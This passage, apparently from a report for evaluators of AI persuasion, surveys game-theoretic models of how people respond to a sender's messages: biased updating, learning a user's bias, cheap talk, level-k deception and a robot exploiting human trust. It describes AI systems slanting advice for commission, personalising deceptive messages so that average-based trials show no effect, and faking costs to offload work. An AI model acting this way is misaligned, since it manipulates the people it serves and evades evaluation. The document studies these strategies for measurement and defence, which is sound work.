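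The 0.43 figure for the halfway judge also assumes that the prosecutor sends a single message. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that splitting information over time never helps a sender against a rational receiver but often helps against this kind of conservative one. Suppose the investigation clears a defendant. The halfway judge should now be certain of innocence, but her belief in guilt falls only to 0.15. If she treats that as her new prior, a second investigation can sometimes still persuade her to convict. With the best second investigation, the overall conviction rate rises from 0.429 to about 0.446. The gain is small, but a chatbot can send many messages, and a limit calculated for one message doesn't cover that case.

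### Less information for more rational people

Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, analyse the logit receiver in general, for a choice between two actions and any number of states. One of their results is that the best scheme reveals less to a more rational receiver, provided that the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does. In the prosecutor's case, this means that the investigation wrongly reports more innocent defendants as guilty when the judge is more rational:

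| β | No message | Scheme built for a rational judge | Best scheme | Innocent defendants reported as guilty under the best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Perfect rationality | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 43% |

A graph of the judge's chance of convicting against her belief in the defendant's guilt shows why. The graph is an S-shaped curve. If a scheme sometimes proves innocence and otherwise leaves her with a belief m, its conviction rate is the height at 0.3 of the straight line between the points on the curve at 0 and m. The prosecutor makes this line as high as possible by choosing the m at which it just touches the upper part of the curve. As β rises, the curve steepens into a step at 0.5 and this m falls towards 0.5, so the prosecutor can mix more innocent defendants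 in with the guilty.

In these rows, the influence of the best scheme rises with β, from about 0.01 at β = 1 to 0.60 for the perfectly rational judge. By contrast, the influence of the small discount on the bus first rose and then vanished, because the discount could never make the bus the better option. The prosecutor can always produce a report that makes conviction the better option, and a more rational judge responds to that report more reliably.

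With more than two states, it also matters how the sender reports the unfavourable ones. Feng and colleagues compare two kinds of scheme, both of which bundle the favourable states into one message. A censorship scheme reveals each unfavourable state truthfully, whereas a direct scheme bundles these into a second message, so the receiver hears only "do it" or "don't". A perfectly rational receiver refuses in every unfavourable state under either scheme, so the sender has no reason to prefer one to the other.

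When the receiver is noisy, a sender can gain by giving details instead of only a recommendation. Suppose a shopping assistant has two equally common kinds of bad product, which leave the buyer 0.2 or 1 unit worse off than buying nothing. At β = 5, a buyer who knows which kind it is buys the milder one 27 per cent of the time and the worse one less than 1 per cent of the time, an average of 14 per cent. A buyer who hears only "not recommended" expects to lose 0.6 and buys 5 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues prove that a censorship scheme is always best for a logit receiver if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. The best direct scheme can fall short of the best scheme overall by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states.

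A sender may not know β. Feng and colleagues show that the best censorship scheme for a perfectly rational receiver still gives the sender at least half of what they could have achieved by knowing β, whatever β is. They also show that this factor of 2 cannot be improved. The prosecutor's example comes close to this limit at high β. With a judge whose β is 100, his original scheme has a conviction rate of about 0.30, while the best scheme for her reaches 0.57. As β grows further, the best rate approaches 0.60, but the original scheme stays at 0.30 because every "guilty" report leaves the judge indifferent, so she convicts half the time. The original scheme reaches 0.60 only if the judge is perfectly rational and is assumed to settle ties in the prosecutor's favour.

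This guarantee is less reassuring for an evaluator than for a sender because it applies to the conviction rate before subtracting any baseline. At β = 5, the best scheme's conviction rate is 1.26 times the original scheme's, but its influence score is 1.43 times the original's.

The guarantee also disappears if the sender's payoff depends on the state as well as on the receiver's action. This is true of a video platform whose revenue depends on what is in the video, but not of a seller who earns the same from every sale. Feng and colleagues prove that with state-dependent payoffs, no scheme can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result across all values of β, even with only two states. Their proof constructs a case and a set of β values for which every scheme does very badly on at least one value in the set. If the sender knows β to within some factor, a guarantee returns for problems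 with two states, and it weakens in proportion to that factor. An AI with a state-dependent payoff therefore has a reason to find out how rational each user is, and an evaluator needs the same information to know the AI's best possible result.

### Receivers who are almost rational

Another approach avoids choosing a particular model of error. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, let the receiver take any action whose expected value is within γ of the best, and allow a worse choice with probability up to δ. They then ask how much the sender can gain if the receiver uses this freedom in the way that is worst for the sender, and in the way that is best. With the sender's payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, both answers are close to the result for a perfectly rational receiver:

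|sender's best result − best result with a rational receiver| ≤ γ / (p × Δ) + δ

Here p is the prior probability of the least likely state, and Δ is the smallest amount by which the right action beats any other when the receiver knows the state. In the prosecutor's case, p is 0.3 and Δ is 1. If the judge tolerates a loss of 0.03, the bound is 0.1, so the prosecutor's best rate lies between 0.5 and 0.7. An exact calculation gives a narrower range, from 0.58 to 0.62.

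The proof makes the sender's scheme slightly more honest. With some small probability, the sender instead recommends what is best for the receiver. This makes every recommendation strictly worth following, so even a careless receiver follows it, and the sender loses little. The same change shows why carelessness cannot help the sender much. If some scheme earned far more from a careless receiver than the maximum possible from a rational one, the sender could add a little honesty until a rational receiver would follow it too. The sender would then earn more than that maximum from the rational receiver, which is impossible.

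The bound holds only if the receiver has a single best action in each state and each action is the single best one in some state. Chen and Lin give an example in which a receiver with two actions never strictly prefers the one the sender wants. The sender earns 1/2 in the standard model, where the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour, but earns nothing under any scheme if the receiver breaks them the other way. The bound also requires γ to be smaller than p × Δ.

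Chen and Lin list logit choice as a special case, but the conversion gives loose bounds. A judge with β = 5 is too noisy for the bound to apply. At β = 100, the bound places the prosecutor's best rate between 0.41 and 0.79, while the exact figure is about 0.57. The bound also doesn't apply to the other two judges, because their updating errors are too large. The theorem therefore supports using the rational model as an approximation only for people who are very nearly rational, not for people whose errors are as large as those in the first table.

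A nearly rational person can still respond to a particular scheme very differently from a fully rational one. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, give the example of an apple seller. A third of the apples are good, and the buyer gains 1 from a good apple and loses 1 on a bad one. The seller calls every good apple and 49.9 per cent of the bad ones "probably good", and sells about two thirds of all the apples. The buyer never buys if he thinks that 32 per cent of apples are good, if he values a good apple at 0.98, or if the seller's randomising device calls 50.1 per cent of the bad apples "probably good". Each of these errors would reduce the influence score from about two thirds to zero.

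A cautious sender can avoid this by aiming slightly above the cutoff. In De Clippel and Zhang's robust version, a prosecutor who thinks the judge's belief may be off by up to ε aims for an accurate belief of 0.5 + ε. With ε = 0.05, he gets convictions in 55 per cent of cases instead of 60. An AI that plans for a margin of error gives up a little influence under ideal conditions, but errors reduce its influence much less. Yang and Zhang find that when several responses are almost equally good, a sender who only ever recommends a single action may achieve half as much as one who uses a richer set of messages.

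Chen and Lin's upper limit does not extend to people who learn from experience. In a repeated version of their model, the receiver does not know the sender's current scheme and judges each message by how earlier ones turned out. The sender can still do almost as well as with a rational receiver, and in one example it does much better. This version may better describe someone who has used an assistant for months and trusts it on its record without knowing how it decides what to tell them.

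### Why biases have no fixed order

De Clippel and Zhang show that ways of updating cannot, in general, be ranked from least to most persuadable, so evaluators cannot count on one worst-case response model to cover every situation. Their result covers updating rules in which, for a given prior, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the accurate one. These rules include those of the conservative and squaring judges, and of a rational receiver who starts from a different prior. For all such rules, Kamenica and Gentzkow's concave-curve method gives the sender's best result once the distortion is built into the sender's payoff.

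De Clippel and Zhang then compare any two of these rules whose distortions can be reversed, meaning that two different accurate beliefs never lead to the same distorted one. Neither rule is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. Bayes' rule is in this class, so no reversible bias makes people always easier or always harder to persuade than a rational person. The proof constructs a problem in which the receiver takes the sender's preferred action at only one exact belief. The two rules reach that belief from different accurate beliefs, and the payoffs are set so that the sender gains on average from the action under one rule and loses under the other.

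The proof works only if the sender's payoff depends on the state. If the payoff depends only on the receiver's action, some comparisons do hold. For example, a sender never does better when the receiver is more conservative. The judges in the first table follow this pattern.

In De Clippel and Zhang's example of the opposite pattern, a manager decides whether to start a venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. Abe gathers the information. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad, and if Abe runs it, he gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. Without information, the manager does not go ahead. If she becomes more than 80 per cent sure that the venture is good, she picks Bob, who takes bigger risks. Abe therefore wants her to be confident enough to go ahead, but no more than 80 per cent sure.

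With a rational manager, Abe's best scheme brings her belief to exactly 80 per cent with probability 5/8, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she instead moves only nine tenths of the way to the accurate belief, Abe can choose a scheme under which the accurate belief is 83 per cent when hers is 80. She then picks him with probability 3/5, and his expected payoff is 0.30. The manager's bias therefore reduces Abe's influence on whether he gets the job from 0.625 to 0.60 by Dahl's measure, but makes him more influential when measured by payoff gain, because he takes on fewer bad ventures.

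A bias can also protect the person who has it. In another of their examples, a firm decides what to reveal to a customer about how well a product suits her. A rational customer buys too often, because the firm recommends the product as often as it can while still persuading her. If she is somewhat biased against the product, the firm has to recommend it only for better matches, and she is better off on average. With enough bias, however, the firm cannot persuade her to buy even a product that suits her perfectly.

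### Learning how one person updates

All these schemes depend on knowing how the receiver responds, so a sender's ignorance might seem to protect people. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study how long that protection lasts. They have AI systems in mind, including assistants built on language models, and their running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. One merchant may take a warning at face value, while another discounts it because an algorithm produced it. The receiver's belief in their model is

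belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × accurate belief

where α measures responsiveness. A rational receiver has α = 1, and the halfway judge has α = 0.5. If the receiver acts at a belief of t, then the accurate belief has to reach

cutoff = prior + (t − prior) / α

For the halfway judge this gives 0.3 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.7, as before. If α is below 2/7, the cutoff is above 1, so the judge does not convict even with proof of guilt.

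The sender in this model does not know α. It deals with the same receiver many times and sees only what the receiver does. One obvious method is binary search, where the sender tries the middle of the possible range and halves the range after each informative response. Pan and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that an error in one direction hurts the sender much more than an error in the other. Suppose the prosecutor faces the halfway judge but thinks that α is 0.45. He gives her slightly better evidence than he needs to, and his conviction rate is 0.40 instead of 0.43. If he thinks that α is 0.55, his evidence never quite convinces her and the rate is zero.

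Their method therefore starts from the cautious end, where the sender assumes an unresponsive receiver, and moves up in steps until a message fails. It then returns to the last value that worked and repeats the process, squaring the step size each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on). The steps shrink so fast that a million interactions require at most six passes. Over T interactions, the sender's total loss relative to a sender who knew α from the start grows in proportion to log log T, compared with log T for binary search. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the log log T rate, and they extend their method to any finite number of states and actions.

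If this model is roughly right, people who use an AI every day are protected only briefly by its ignorance of how they update. An evaluator who measures influence in a first conversation could then miss most of the AI's later influence. But the model makes the sender's task easy, because the receiver has a single unknown trait that never changes, and the sender knows the receiver's payoffs and prior and sees every action without error. When the prior is also unknown, Pan and colleagues have a method that achieves the same fast rate for two states and two actions. In general, the loss must then grow at least as fast as log T, and they leave open whether any method achieves that rate.

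Pan and colleagues also show that a receiver of this kind is never worse off with the sender's messages than without them. This result depends on the receiver underreacting to the messages, and it fails for the judge who overreacts by squaring the likelihood ratio. Under the prosecutor's best scheme, that judge convicts more innocent people than guilty ones.

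## When the person reasons about the AI's motives

If an AI adviser cannot commit to a known scheme as the prosecutor does, the people it advises have to consider what it stands to gain. Game theorists call this cheap talk if sending a message also does not itself lower the sender's payoff. In equilibrium, according to *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023), a sender who has learned the true state cannot gain by switching to a message that would produce a different belief.

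### A recommendation game

Suppose an AI recommends a savings account. An honest recommendation names the account that suits the person best, and a slanted one names an account that pays the AI's owner a commission. The person cannot tell which kind it is, and either follows it or ignores it. In this invented example the payoffs are:

| | Person follows | Person ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AI is honest | AI 1, person 1 | AI 0, person 0 |
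| AI slants | AI 2, person −1 | AI 0, person 0 |

Without a recommendation, the person has nothing to follow, so the baseline is zero and the influence score is the probability that the person follows the recommendation.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the person followed the AI's recommendation with any probability above zero, slanting would give the AI twice the payoff of honesty, so it would always slant. A person who knew this would ignore the recommendation. So the person never follows in any Nash equilibrium, and the influence score is 0. Both sides would do better if the AI were honest and the person followed, which would give each of them a payoff of 1.

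If the AI could commit to being honest slightly more than half the time, and the person knew it, a perfectly rational person would always follow its recommendations. The influence score would be 1, and the AI would earn almost 1.5 per recommendation. An evaluator who assumes perfect rationality can therefore get either the lowest or the highest possible score for the same person and the same payoffs, depending on whether the AI can commit.

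The argument is simpler still when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Crawford (2019) explains it in *Deceived while Rational?*, a lecture on game-theoretic models of deception. If a message carried information, the receiver could use it to do better. Whatever the receiver gains the sender loses, so the sender would do better to send an uninformative message. In equilibrium, the receiver ignores all messages, so they don't affect the game. When interests partly overlap, the sender can convey some information. Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the sender makes this information deliberately vague, and can convey more of it the closer the interests are.

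### Noisy choice with correct beliefs

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point in which the choice probabilities that players expect of each other match those that result when players act on those expectations.

Let f be the probability that the person follows and h the probability that the AI is honest. Honesty earns the AI f on average and slanting earns it 2f, so honesty is worse by f. Following is worth h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 to the person, and ignoring is worth 0. If both sides use the logit rule with the same λ,

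h = σ(−λf) and f = σ(λ(2h − 1))

At λ = 1, one can solve these equations by guessing and correcting. If the person follows half the time, the AI is honest 38 per cent of the time. Following is then worth −0.24, so the person follows 44 per cent of the time. Starting again from 44 per cent gives 45 per cent, and the figure hardly changes after that.

The same procedure fails at λ = 5 because each correction overshoots. If the person follows often, the AI nearly always slants, so the person should almost never follow. But then the AI has little to gain from slanting and is honest almost half the time, so the person should follow quite often. The guesses end up alternating between about 2 and 45 per cent. There is still exactly one solution, because the follow rate calculated from the equations falls as the assumed rate rises, and the two are equal at 15 per cent.

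| λ | AI is honest, in equilibrium | Person follows, in equilibrium | Person who expects honesty follows | Person who expects slant follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With correct beliefs, influence falls steadily as choice becomes sharper. The AI's honesty falls and then recovers, because the AI has less reason to prefer slanting as the person stops following. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that as the noise vanishes, logit equilibria approach some of the Nash equilibria. This game has many, because the AI can be honest anywhere from never to half the time without giving the person a reason to follow. The logit equilibria approach the one with the most honesty. An evaluator who scored only how often the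 AI was honest would rate it the same at both ends of the table, where its influence is 0.50 and 0.

These figures assume that the AI and the person have the same λ, but there is no good reason to expect that. If the person has λ = 5 but the AI never makes an error, the AI always slants and the person knows it. The rate at which the person follows the AI then drops from 15 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and the AI's average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.01. An AI that is sometimes honest by mistake gives the person some reason to follow it, which is a weak substitute for commitment that a more capable AI loses.

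### One or two steps of reasoning

The last two columns of the table come from level-k reasoning with noisy choice. In this model, the level-0 AI is honest and the level-0 person is credulous. A level-1 person expects honesty, so following seems worth 1 and the person follows with probability σ(λ). A level-1 AI expects a credulous person, so it slants. A level-2 person expects the AI to slant, so following seems worth −1 and the person follows with probability σ(−λ).

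All the response models in the table use the same choice rule, σ(λV), where V is what the person thinks following is worth. Raising λ makes people act more consistently on V, whether or not V is right. A higher λ therefore lowers influence in equilibrium, where beliefs are correct and following has a negative value, but raises it when people naively expect honesty. At λ = 5, the score is 0.99 for a level-1 person and 0.007 for a level-2 person. An evaluator could not determine which score applies by measuring how consistently people choose, because level-1 and level-2 people are equally consistent.

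The level-2 person's belief is correct for an AI that never errs and always slants its advice, but they don't check whether the AI they are using fits it. If that AI were honest, they would lose almost all the benefit of its advice. A low influence score can therefore mean that someone is safe from bad advice or that they are missing good advice.

### What level 0 does

The level-1 person trusts the AI only because the level-0 AI was assumed to be honest. Other assumptions give other scores:

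| Assumed level-0 AI | Level-1 person follows, λ = 1 | Level-1 person follows, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Honest half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always slants | 0.27 | 0.007 |

Game theorists usually choose the middle row. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, have level-0 players pick at random, and call this "a placeholder assumption". Crawford accepts random level-0 play for games without communication, where the evidence largely fits it. For games with messages, he argues for truthful level-0 senders and credulous level-0 receivers because, he says, people who hear a message first work out what it literally means, even if it comes from an enemy, and only then think about incentives. He describes the evidence for this as limited. His assumption is a reasonable starting point for an assistant that gives advice in plain language,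 but less obviously so for one that reorders a list.

In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels and know the true relative proportions of those levels. The shares follow a Poisson distribution,

share taking k steps = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues find that an average of about 1.5 fits many games. At that value, 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two and the rest take more.

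In the recommendation game with an honest level 0, this makes the two-step person less suspicious than the level-2 person of the level-k model. The two-step person thinks 40 per cent of AIs are honest and 60 per cent slant, so they expect following to be worth −0.2, while the level-2 person expects −1. With λ = 5, the two-step person follows 27 per cent of the time and the level-2 person follows 0.7 per cent of the time. If τ were below 1, the two-step person would think most AIs were honest and would usually follow.

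If everyone in a population always takes the option they think best, and level 0 is honest and credulous, the following rate is 56 per cent, which is the share of people who take no steps of reasoning or one. If level-0 play is random instead, those same people follow only half the time, and the rate falls to 28 per cent. The average number of steps is 1.5 in both cases, so an evaluator could know exactly how deeply people reason and still get the following rate wrong by a factor of two.

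The model is also hard to apply to AI. Camerer and colleagues assume that people are right about how common the shallower players are, which is plausible if everyone comes from one population. But one company's assistant may talk to millions of users, and they can't infer how likely it is to slant its advice from the distribution of human thinking steps.

Noisy choice and limited depth of reasoning can be combined in one family of models. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) defines a quantal cognitive hierarchy by how sharply players choose, how many are at each level, and what level 0 does. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. The one-step person with a random level 0 is an extreme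 example. They may choose very sharply, but they treat the AI as if its λ were zero, so they never consider that a commission might affect what it recommends.

### Lying about D-Day

An enemy's costless message therefore has no effect in equilibrium, but people do fall for such messages. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains this by mixing boundedly rational players with fully rational ones. His example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944, though he admits that the real history was much more complicated. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, the Germans concentrated their defences there, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford wants to explain why the Germans paid attention to something so easy to fake, and why the Allies did not pretend to aim at Normandy and attack Calais, which was the better target.

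The Allies send a message, "Calais" or "Normandy", and then both sides choose at the same time. An earlier version of the work, Crawford (2001), sets out the payoffs in full. The Allies' gains are below, with 1.4 as the value of an undefended Calais, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain:

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
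| Allies attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is, the message makes no difference. The Allies attack Calais 42 per cent of the time, the Germans defend Normandy 42 per cent of the time, and the game is worth 0.58 to the Allies.

Crawford then adds players who reason a fixed number of steps from a truthful or credulous level 0. The German players of this kind are either believers, who defend the place named in the message, or inverters, who defend the other one. The Allied ones are either liars or truth-tellers, and both attack Calais because they expect the message to lead the Germans to defend Normandy. Liars announce Normandy and expect the Germans to believe it, while truth-tellers announce Calais and expect the Germans to invert it. The remaining players on each side are sophisticated, meaning they know the proportions of all the types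 and respond optimally to them.

Suppose 45 per cent of possible German commanders are believers, 15 per cent are inverters and 40 per cent are sophisticated. Among possible Allied commanders, 60 per cent are liars, 20 per cent are truth-tellers and 20 per cent are sophisticated. These proportions are invented, but they meet Crawford's conditions. A sophisticated Allied commander announces Calais and attacks Normandy. This succeeds against the believers and the sophisticated Germans, and earns 0.85. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais would succeed only against the believers and earn 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63.

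The sophisticated Germans defend Calais knowing that half of all "Calais" messages come from truth-tellers, who will attack Calais, and half from sophisticated commanders, who will attack Normandy. They choose Calais because they lose 0.5 on average by defending it and would lose 0.7 by defending Normandy. Averaged over all the Allied commanders they might face, sophisticated Germans lose 0.20, inverters 0.28 and believers 1.04. Without messages, each would lose 0.58.

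So naive players give rational senders a reason to lie and rational receivers a reason to let some lies succeed. The equilibrium depends on the mix of player types. Crawford calculates that if believers are three times as common as inverters, the Allies should announce Calais and attack Normandy as long as believers make up less than 58 per cent of Germans and sophisticated commanders less than 26 per cent of the Allies. With more believers than that, the Allies do better to announce Normandy and attack Calais, because enough Germans would believe the lie to make the larger prize worth trying for.

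### Believers and inverters in an average

The message's influence score is the chance that the Germans defend Calais after hearing "Calais" minus the chance that they defend it after hearing "Normandy". The score is +1 for a believer and −1 for an inverter. It is 0 for a sophisticated German in this equilibrium, because he defends Calais after either message. The average is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

Now suppose that believers and inverters each make up 30 per cent. The average score is 0, although the message determines what 60 per cent of the commanders do. Channel capacity computed from the averaged probabilities is also 0. Computing it separately for each commander and then averaging gives 0.6 bits, since the message carries one bit to every believer and inverter.

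If the Allies cannot tell the two types apart, the zero fairly describes what they can achieve by choosing a message. An AI that talks to people one at a time may be able to tell them apart. It could then announce Normandy to the believers and Calais to the inverters, attack Calais both times, and win the larger prize from everyone. A trial that gave everyone the same message and reported the average would show no effect, so an evaluator of a personalised system needs to look at individuals, or at least at groups that might respond in opposite directions.

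A true message can also influence an inverter. Crawford's 2019 lecture includes an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* in which the fleeing general Cao Cao must choose between a good road and a bad one. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the bad road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and walks into the ambush. An audit that checked only for false statements would miss this influence, because the fires truthfully signalled where Kongming was.

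### When rational players protect the naive

If sophisticated players are common on both sides, deception no longer helps the deceiver. Suppose that 80 per cent of Germans are sophisticated, 15 per cent believe the message and 5 per cent invert it, while 80 per cent of Allied commanders are sophisticated, 15 per cent are liars and 5 per cent are truth-tellers. Because more Germans believe the message than invert it, the sophisticated ones lean slightly against it. They defend Calais 54 per cent of the time after hearing "Calais" and 67 per cent of the time after hearing "Normandy". Across all Germans, the chance that Calais is defended is 58 per cent after either message.

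Sophisticated Allied commanders make a similar adjustment, so the overall chance of an attack on Calais is 42 per cent after either message. Every type on both sides then does exactly as well as in the game without messages. The believers still follow the message, but doing so no longer leaves them worse off.

The average influence score is again 0 here, but for a different reason than when believers and inverters balanced by chance. The three kinds of score also don't all match. Dahl's difference is 1 for each believer but 0 for the population, and the Allies' payoff gain from being able to send messages is also 0.

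This protection depends on the sender not knowing which type of person it is addressing. The sophisticated Germans protect the believers only because an Allied commander must choose one plan for all of them. An AI that could identify a believer from earlier conversations would not need to consider how more sceptical people respond. The protection also requires many sophisticated people, and an average of 1.5 thinking steps does not suggest that they are common.

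### One step ahead

Crawford's lecture uses stock analysts who exaggerate as an example of partly shared interests. A sender knows the true quality of something, S, on a scale from 1 to 5, and reports a number M. The receiver wants to act on the true value, but the sender wants the receiver to act as if it were b points higher. A credulous receiver takes the report at face value, so a level-1 sender reports S + b. In this version of the model, a level-1 receiver responds to a level-1 sender, so they subtract b. A level-2 sender expects that and adds 2b, a level-2 receiver subtracts 2b, and so on.

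If a shopping assistant with b = 1 gives 3 stars to a product that deserves 2, a level-1 buyer correctly reads the rating as 2. If the assistant reasons one step further and gives the product 4 stars, the same buyer reads the rating as 3, which is what the assistant wants. Away from the ends of the scale, a sender always gets its preferred outcome when it reasons one step ahead of the receiver, and the receiver always recovers the truth when both reason at the same level.

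In this model, receivers at every finite level raise their estimate by one star when the report goes up by one star, and differ only in how much they subtract. But in equilibrium, reports have no effect once b reaches 2. An evaluator who measured only how much buyers respond to an extra star would therefore find full influence at every finite level, and could not tell which buyers the assistant was deceiving.

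*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated players to study how much a player gains over repeated dealings by reasoning one step further than the other player. In the main game, a sender has 1 unit to divide in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything that round. The receiver knows of only three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, but one will settle for 10 per cent and the other for 50 per cent. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind it is facing. Refusing low offers makes the last two kinds raise them but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from a random sender.

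A deeper sender can simulate this receiver and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the greedy senders would almost never make, and then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, the low ones never count as evidence against randomness. The receiver keeps believing through all 12 rounds that the sender is random, and accepts what it gets. The deceptive sender keeps 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expects.

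Alon and colleagues describe shallow reasoners as formally incapable of seeing through deeper ones, since modelling a deeper reasoner would require them to model themselves from outside. That is true within the hierarchy, but much of the receiver's trouble in this game arises because its list of possible senders leaves out strategic ones. People can suspect a hidden motive without being able to identify it, and the proposed defence, ℵ-IPOMDP, gives the receiver a version of that ability.

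It adds two tests. The first checks whether the sender's behaviour looks typical of any known type. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers for each type, compresses them with the file-compression program gzip, and checks whether the real sequence compresses about as well. A sender who repeats the same low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random. The second test compares the receiver's total earnings with what each known type would have provided. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. If no types remain, it stops trying to interpret the sender and refuses every further offer, even though this costs it money too.

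The deceptive sender knows about the tests and can predict when they will fail, so it still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn a plausible amount. In Alon and colleagues' example, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's drops by more than 40 per cent. Much of this effect comes from the threat to walk away, and a sender that insists on keeping half sometimes chooses not to play.

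The defence can also reduce the receiver's earnings. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for the two tests, and none was best against all the senders. Strict settings often led the receiver to mistake a truly random sender for a deceiver and give up the income. Against the deceiver that settles for 10 per cent, some settings reduced the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no defence. The tests also react to innocent mistakes, errors in the receiver's model and unexpected generosity. They compare the result of oversensitive settings to paranoia.

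The second game is pure conflict. One player may know which of two payoff tables applies, and the other tries to infer it from that player's moves. An informed player who reasons more deeply than the opponent starts by playing as if the other table applied. The opponent then makes the worst possible choice and loses 4 per round. An opponent who reasons one step deeper than the bluffer recognises the bluff and gains 2 per round. With the defence, the bluffer notices that this opponent is behaving strangely and switches to the move with the best worst case, so both sides end up with 0.

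All the players in these simulations are programs, so the results don't directly show how often people would notice. Unlike the other response models in this comparison, the simulations let the person stop dealing with the AI altogether. An evaluator whose model leaves out this option will overstate what an AI can gain from people who would leave, and will miss the concessions the AI makes to keep them.

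*AVCORP* (2026) takes a more direct approach for agents built on language models, which other agents can deceive. It has an agent consider what the other party wants it to believe, and why. The first layer of the method labels statements using a list of 37 tactics drawn from theories of deception. The level-2 person in the recommendation game reasons similarly, but assumes the other party has a motive instead of looking for evidence of one in what it says.

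## When the AI itself plans with a model of the person

An AI that plans around people needs its own model of how they respond. Most work on how that model affects the AI's choices uses games between one robot and one person that are small enough to solve by hand.

### Carrying plates

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person who set a table in two trips. On each trip, only one of them can carry plates, up to two at a time. Each gains 1 for every plate on the table at the end. Whoever carries u plates on a trip loses θu², where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, so each would rather the other did the work. The person does not know the robot's θ and has to infer it from how many plates the robot carries.

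The robot can plan with any of four models of the person. A conservative robot acts as if the person already knew its θ, which leads to a Nash equilibrium. An optimistic robot assumes it can make the person believe any θ it chooses. A third robot treats the person as rational, and therefore aware that the robot may be acting to influence their beliefs. The fourth assumes a trusting person, who learns from the robot's actions but takes the robot to be conservative and so, like a level-k player, stops reasoning one step too early.

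| Robot's model of the person | Robot carries on each trip | Person carries on each trip | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's θ | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Will believe anything | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, uniform prior | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting, uniform prior | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, Boltzmann prior | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
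| Trusting, Boltzmann prior | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The priors are the person's beliefs about θ before the first trip. The uniform prior gives equal weight to all values from 0 to 1.5, and the Boltzmann prior puts most weight on low values. The people in this table always choose what looks best to them, so "Boltzmann" does not refer to noisy choice here.

A robot that wasn't trying to mislead the person would carry a second plate only if θ were below 1/3, because the second plate adds 1 to its reward and subtracts 3θ. A trusting person who sees it carry one plate therefore concludes that θ is between 1/3 and 1, since above 1 the robot would carry none. With the uniform prior, the person's average estimate of θ is 2/3. The robot seems to find the work hard, so the person carries the next two plates.

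A rational person allows for the possibility that the robot is pretending. If the trick works, the robot gets 3 − θ instead of 4 − 8θ, which is better whenever θ is above 1/7. From one plate, the person can therefore infer only that θ is between 1/7 and 1, so their average estimate is 4/7. Like the prosecutor's rational judge, they understand the strategy and still go along with it, because their estimate is high enough for them to take over. The estimate of 4/7 is right on average across all the robots that would behave this way, but much too high for this one.

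Under the Boltzmann prior, the two models predict different responses. Bringing a single plate raises the trusting person's estimate to 0.43, above the threshold of 1/3, so the person carries. It does not convince a rational person, who was already fairly sure that the robot's costs were low, so the robot carries all four plates instead. If the baseline is a conservative robot, bringing one plate has an influence score of 1 on the trusting person and 0 on the rational one. When the trick works, the robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2 and the table is left one plate short.

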